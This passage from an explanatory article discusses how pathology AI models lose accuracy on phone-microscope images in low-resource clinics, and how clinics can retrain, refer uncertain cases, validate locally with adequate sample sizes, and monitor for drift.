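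The study did not test whether diagnoses improved. Hou and Huang had hoped to test this on the Erbil prostate biopsies, using benign glands and supporting tissue as the comparison regions. But only 58 of 105 scans contained enough of both, even with dense sampling. Further checks left too few patients for a grading test. A needle biopsy may not contain enough normal tissue for this kind of correction.

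### Training on local images

Training on images from the clinic avoids having to guess how they will differ from the original training images, and earlier results support this approach. Training on a small share of Swedish slides restored most of the accuracy that a Dutch-trained prostate model lost in Sweden, and training on a few hundred photographs from a new phone did much the same for the cervical model in Zambia.

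*Adapting DeepLabV3+ for biopsy cervical cancer lesion segmentation* (Nakasi, Wamozo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger local collection, built at the Uganda Cancer Institute in Kampala. The team used phones attached to microscopes to take 5,966 photographs of H&E-stained cervical biopsies at 40× magnification, all with the same aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity. Pathologists outlined 21 features, such as crowded glands and nests of malignant cells, and two of them reviewed each image. The team then trained a network to draw these outlines.

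The network's average intersection over union was 75.8%. Its Dice score was 85.6% averaged over the 21 features alone, and 93.1% when the background, which fills more than 85% of the pixels, was included.

The paper gives two accounts of how the team separated training images from validation images. According to the methods section, they expanded the collection to 23,160 images by making altered copies of the photographs, then split it at random. Copies of the same photograph would then usually have ended up in both sets, which inflates the score. According to the discussion, they split the original photographs before copying them. The second account fits the paper's figure of about 597 originals behind the validation images, or 10% of all originals. If each photograph had the same number of copies, a random split of the expanded collection would have drawn on about 2,000 originals.

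Under either account, photographs of one patient could have been in both sets, because the paper doesn't mention separating patients or give their number. The team had no separate test set and also used the validation results to decide when to stop training. All the images came from one hospital, and only 57 showed precancer, the stage at which treatment can prevent cancer. Nakasi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the result a proof of concept. It shows that a hospital in a low-resource setting can collect and label phone images of tissue on a useful scale, but not how accurately the network would diagnose a patient or how it would perform on tissue stained at another hospital.

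### Sending difficult cases to a person

A system can also check image quality before the model runs and reject faulty images. MSIntuit, a product that screens bowel cancer slides for microsatellite instability, checks for large blurred regions, pen marks and slides with too little tumour. Matzko and colleagues report that pathologists couldn't see some of the blur the check detected, and that the model was less accurate without the check. This agrees with the stress test in which blur too mild to trouble people caused a model to make errors.

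A quality check won't flag a sharp image of an unfamiliar disease or stain. Uncertainty methods are meant to catch these cases using the model's output. The simplest method refers a case to a person when its score is close to the operating threshold. Another is to train several models and refer the cases where their outputs differ. The first method misses an error when the wrong score is far from the threshold, and the second misses it when the models all make the same mistake.

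Changing the camera can also move some cases' scores out of the range that the system refers. The next table uses the earlier example of 10,000 people, 300 of whom have the disease, but the system now refers everyone whose score is within 0.5 of the 1.125 threshold.

| | Original camera | Camera that lowers every score by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a person | 2,108 (21%) | 558 (6%) |
| People with the disease among those referred | 33 | 95 |
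| Missed by the system | 5 | 38 |
| Sensitivity in cases the system classified | 98% | 82% |

With the new camera, the system refers about a quarter as many people and misses more than seven times as many cases. Most healthy people now score well below the threshold, so the system appears more certain. A manager who saw only the drop in referrals might think the images had improved.

Reports of a system's accuracy should include the share of cases it refused, since a system can raise its accuracy by refusing more. Suppose 300 people have the disease. A system that classifies everyone with a sensitivity of 85% finds 255 of them. A second system refuses 30% of images and has a sensitivity of 95% on the rest, so it finds about 200. Using the second system leads to more diagnoses only if the clinic later diagnoses at least 62% of the 90 people with the disease whose images the system refused.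 A clinic without access to a pathologist may not manage that.

Refusals may also be more common among people with the disease, for example if bleeding or inflammation obscures the cells. A report should therefore give the refusal rate separately for people with and without the disease. It should also give the sensitivity with every refused case of disease counted as missed, because those cases will be missed if nobody follows them up.

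### Which scanners an authorised product may use

Buying an authorised product may not avoid these difficulties, because the authorisation may cover only certain equipment. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Paige Prostate for use with slides digitised on one scanner, the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, and displayed in Paige's own viewing software. The agency also authorises scanners, which Matzko and colleagues describe as typically supporting 20× and 40× magnification. They note that some image management software works only with one manufacturer's equipment.

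A photograph taken by phone through an eyepiece is outside such a limit. The American rules don't bind a clinic in Kenya or Uganda, but the evidence behind the product still covers only scanned slides, because that is what the manufacturer tested. To include phones, a manufacturer would have to specify the models, adapters and settings, and test them. It might have to repeat some of that work whenever a phone maker replaced a model or updated its camera software.

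According to Matzko and colleagues, European regulation has allowed laboratories to use AI outside its intended scope, with caution, if no better alternative exists. British rules exempt some tools that a health institution develops and uses in-house, also only if there is no alternative. A clinic with no scanner and no pathologist could make a strong case under either condition. Even with permission to use a model on phone images, the clinic would still need to test the model's accuracy on them itself.

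### Testing a system in the clinic

A useful local test resembles routine care as closely as possible. The clinic enrols consecutive patients, so nobody can leave out difficult cases. Its own staff prepare the slides and photograph them with the device they will use later. The results include inadequate slides and rejected images.

Each patient also needs a reference diagnosis from someone who hasn't seen the AI's output, since even experienced pathologists give weight to it. Biopsy is the best reference for many diseases, as long as patients with negative results also have a biopsy.

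The clinic should set the operating threshold on a separate group of patients and leave it unchanged during the test. According to Matzko and colleagues, MSIntuit and another product, Galen Prostate, use 30 slides or cases for calibration at a new site. That is enough for a rough adjustment, but if a clinic had 30 patients with the disease and set the threshold so that 29 tested positive, there would still be about a one in ten chance that the true sensitivity was below 88%.

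For the test itself, the number of patients with the disease determines how precisely the clinic can measure sensitivity. If p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval, the number needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 patients with the disease. In the five-country cervical trial, 2.9% of the women with a confirmed status had CIN2+. At that prevalence, a clinic would have to screen about 4,800 people to find 138 cases.

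| Margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% | Patients with the disease | People tested at 2.9% prevalence | People tested at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 5 points | 138 | 4,800 | 460 |
| 3 points | 384 | 13,200 | 1,300 |

These requirements are averages, so a clinic that screened 4,800 people would have roughly an even chance of finding fewer than 138 cases. It would need to screen about 5,300 to be 90% sure of finding at least 138. A referral hospital could find that many cases much sooner, but its patients may have more obvious disease, which would make the model look better than it would in screening.

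Biopsying everyone with a negative result may be impractical or unethical, but biopsying only a small sample of them leaves the number of missed cases very uncertain. If the model has a sensitivity of 90%, it will miss about 14 of the 138 cases. A random 10% of the negative results would contain only one or two of those, so a single extra case could nearly double the estimated number of misses.

Few clinics can screen 4,800 people before they start using a model, but a smaller test can still reveal a serious failure. For example, a clinic could accept a model only if it finds at least 27 of 30 cases, which would require screening about 1,000 people at 2.9% prevalence. If the camera had reduced the model's true sensitivity to 74%, as in the earlier example, the model would pass only about 3% of the time. A true sensitivity of 85% would be much harder to distinguish from 90%.

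Before the results affect care, the clinic can run the system silently. Staff photograph slides and the software analyses them, but patients receive their usual diagnosis and nobody treating them sees the output. A silent period can reveal problems that stored images can't, such as power cuts, failed uploads, a poor batch of stain or a nurse who has too little time to refocus. If the reference diagnosis comes from the same period, the silent period also supplies the cases for the accuracy test. The clinic should decide in advance who will compare the software's output with the usual diagnosis and how soon, so that a patient whose cancer the usual reading missed doesn't wait for the study to end.

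A silent period can't show how staff will respond to the output, because they never see it. The clinic would need a supervised trial afterwards to find out whether nurses or pathologists follow wrong advice, and whether patients who test positive get treatment.

### Noticing when accuracy falls

A system's accuracy can change after it passes a test, as the Kenyan and Tanzanian laboratories found when new staining reagents arrived. Reference diagnoses may take months, so researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require them.

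Guan and Zhou (2026) compared two kinds of warning in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text, to separate tumour from normal patches in Camelyon17. Three hospitals that shared a type of scanner served as the reference. The other two, Sites 4 and 5, each used a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of these two sites.

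The first kind of warning measures how far the images' features have moved from the reference. The second looks at the model's confidence. If pᵢ is the stated probability of tumour for patch i, their main index is

confidence = 2 × average of |pᵢ − 0.5|

This is 0 if every probability is 50% and 1 if every probability is 0% or 100%.

| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image shift, Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of normal variation | about 130 | about 270 |
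| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The images had changed greatly at both hospitals, but the model became less accurate only at the one where, by this measure, they had changed less. An alarm based on the images alone would have been a false alarm at Site 5. The confidence index moved in the same direction as the AUC at both hospitals.

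Two hospitals are too few to establish that this will usually happen. The 20 batches from each hospital share its stain and scanner, so they aren't 20 independent tests. Every batch was also half tumour, but in a clinic the mix of patients would vary, and that alone would change the average confidence.

Input monitoring can also miss a loss of accuracy, although this study didn't include such a case. If 3% of patients have a disease, a fault that affects only their cells barely changes the average image. A change in how pathologists define a disease doesn't alter the images at all. If a clinic starts to see subtler lesions, the model may miss more of them even though the monitor detects almost no change in the slides.

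A model's confidence can also be misleading. When the camera in the earlier example lowers every score by 1, the average distance between a person's score and the threshold rises from 1.27 to 2.10. A monitor based on this distance would show higher confidence, even though the model was missing about five times as many cases. The share of people who test positive would be a better warning here, since it falls from 15.5% to 3.9%. But that share also falls if the clinic begins to see healthier patients, so staff would have to investigate the cause.

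A clinic can separate these causes with control slides. Each week, staff could photograph the same ten slides and compare the model's scores with its original scores. The tissue and stain stay nearly the same, so a consistent change suggests a change in the camera, the lamp or the software. If repeated photographs of one slide usually differ by about 0.3 on the example's scale, ten slides would measure the average shift to within about 0.2, easily enough to detect a shift of 1. To check a new batch of stain, the laboratory could use it on fresh sections cut from a stored block of control tissue. Neither check would detect a change in the patients, so the clinic would still need reference diagnoses for some new cases, including some that the model called negative.
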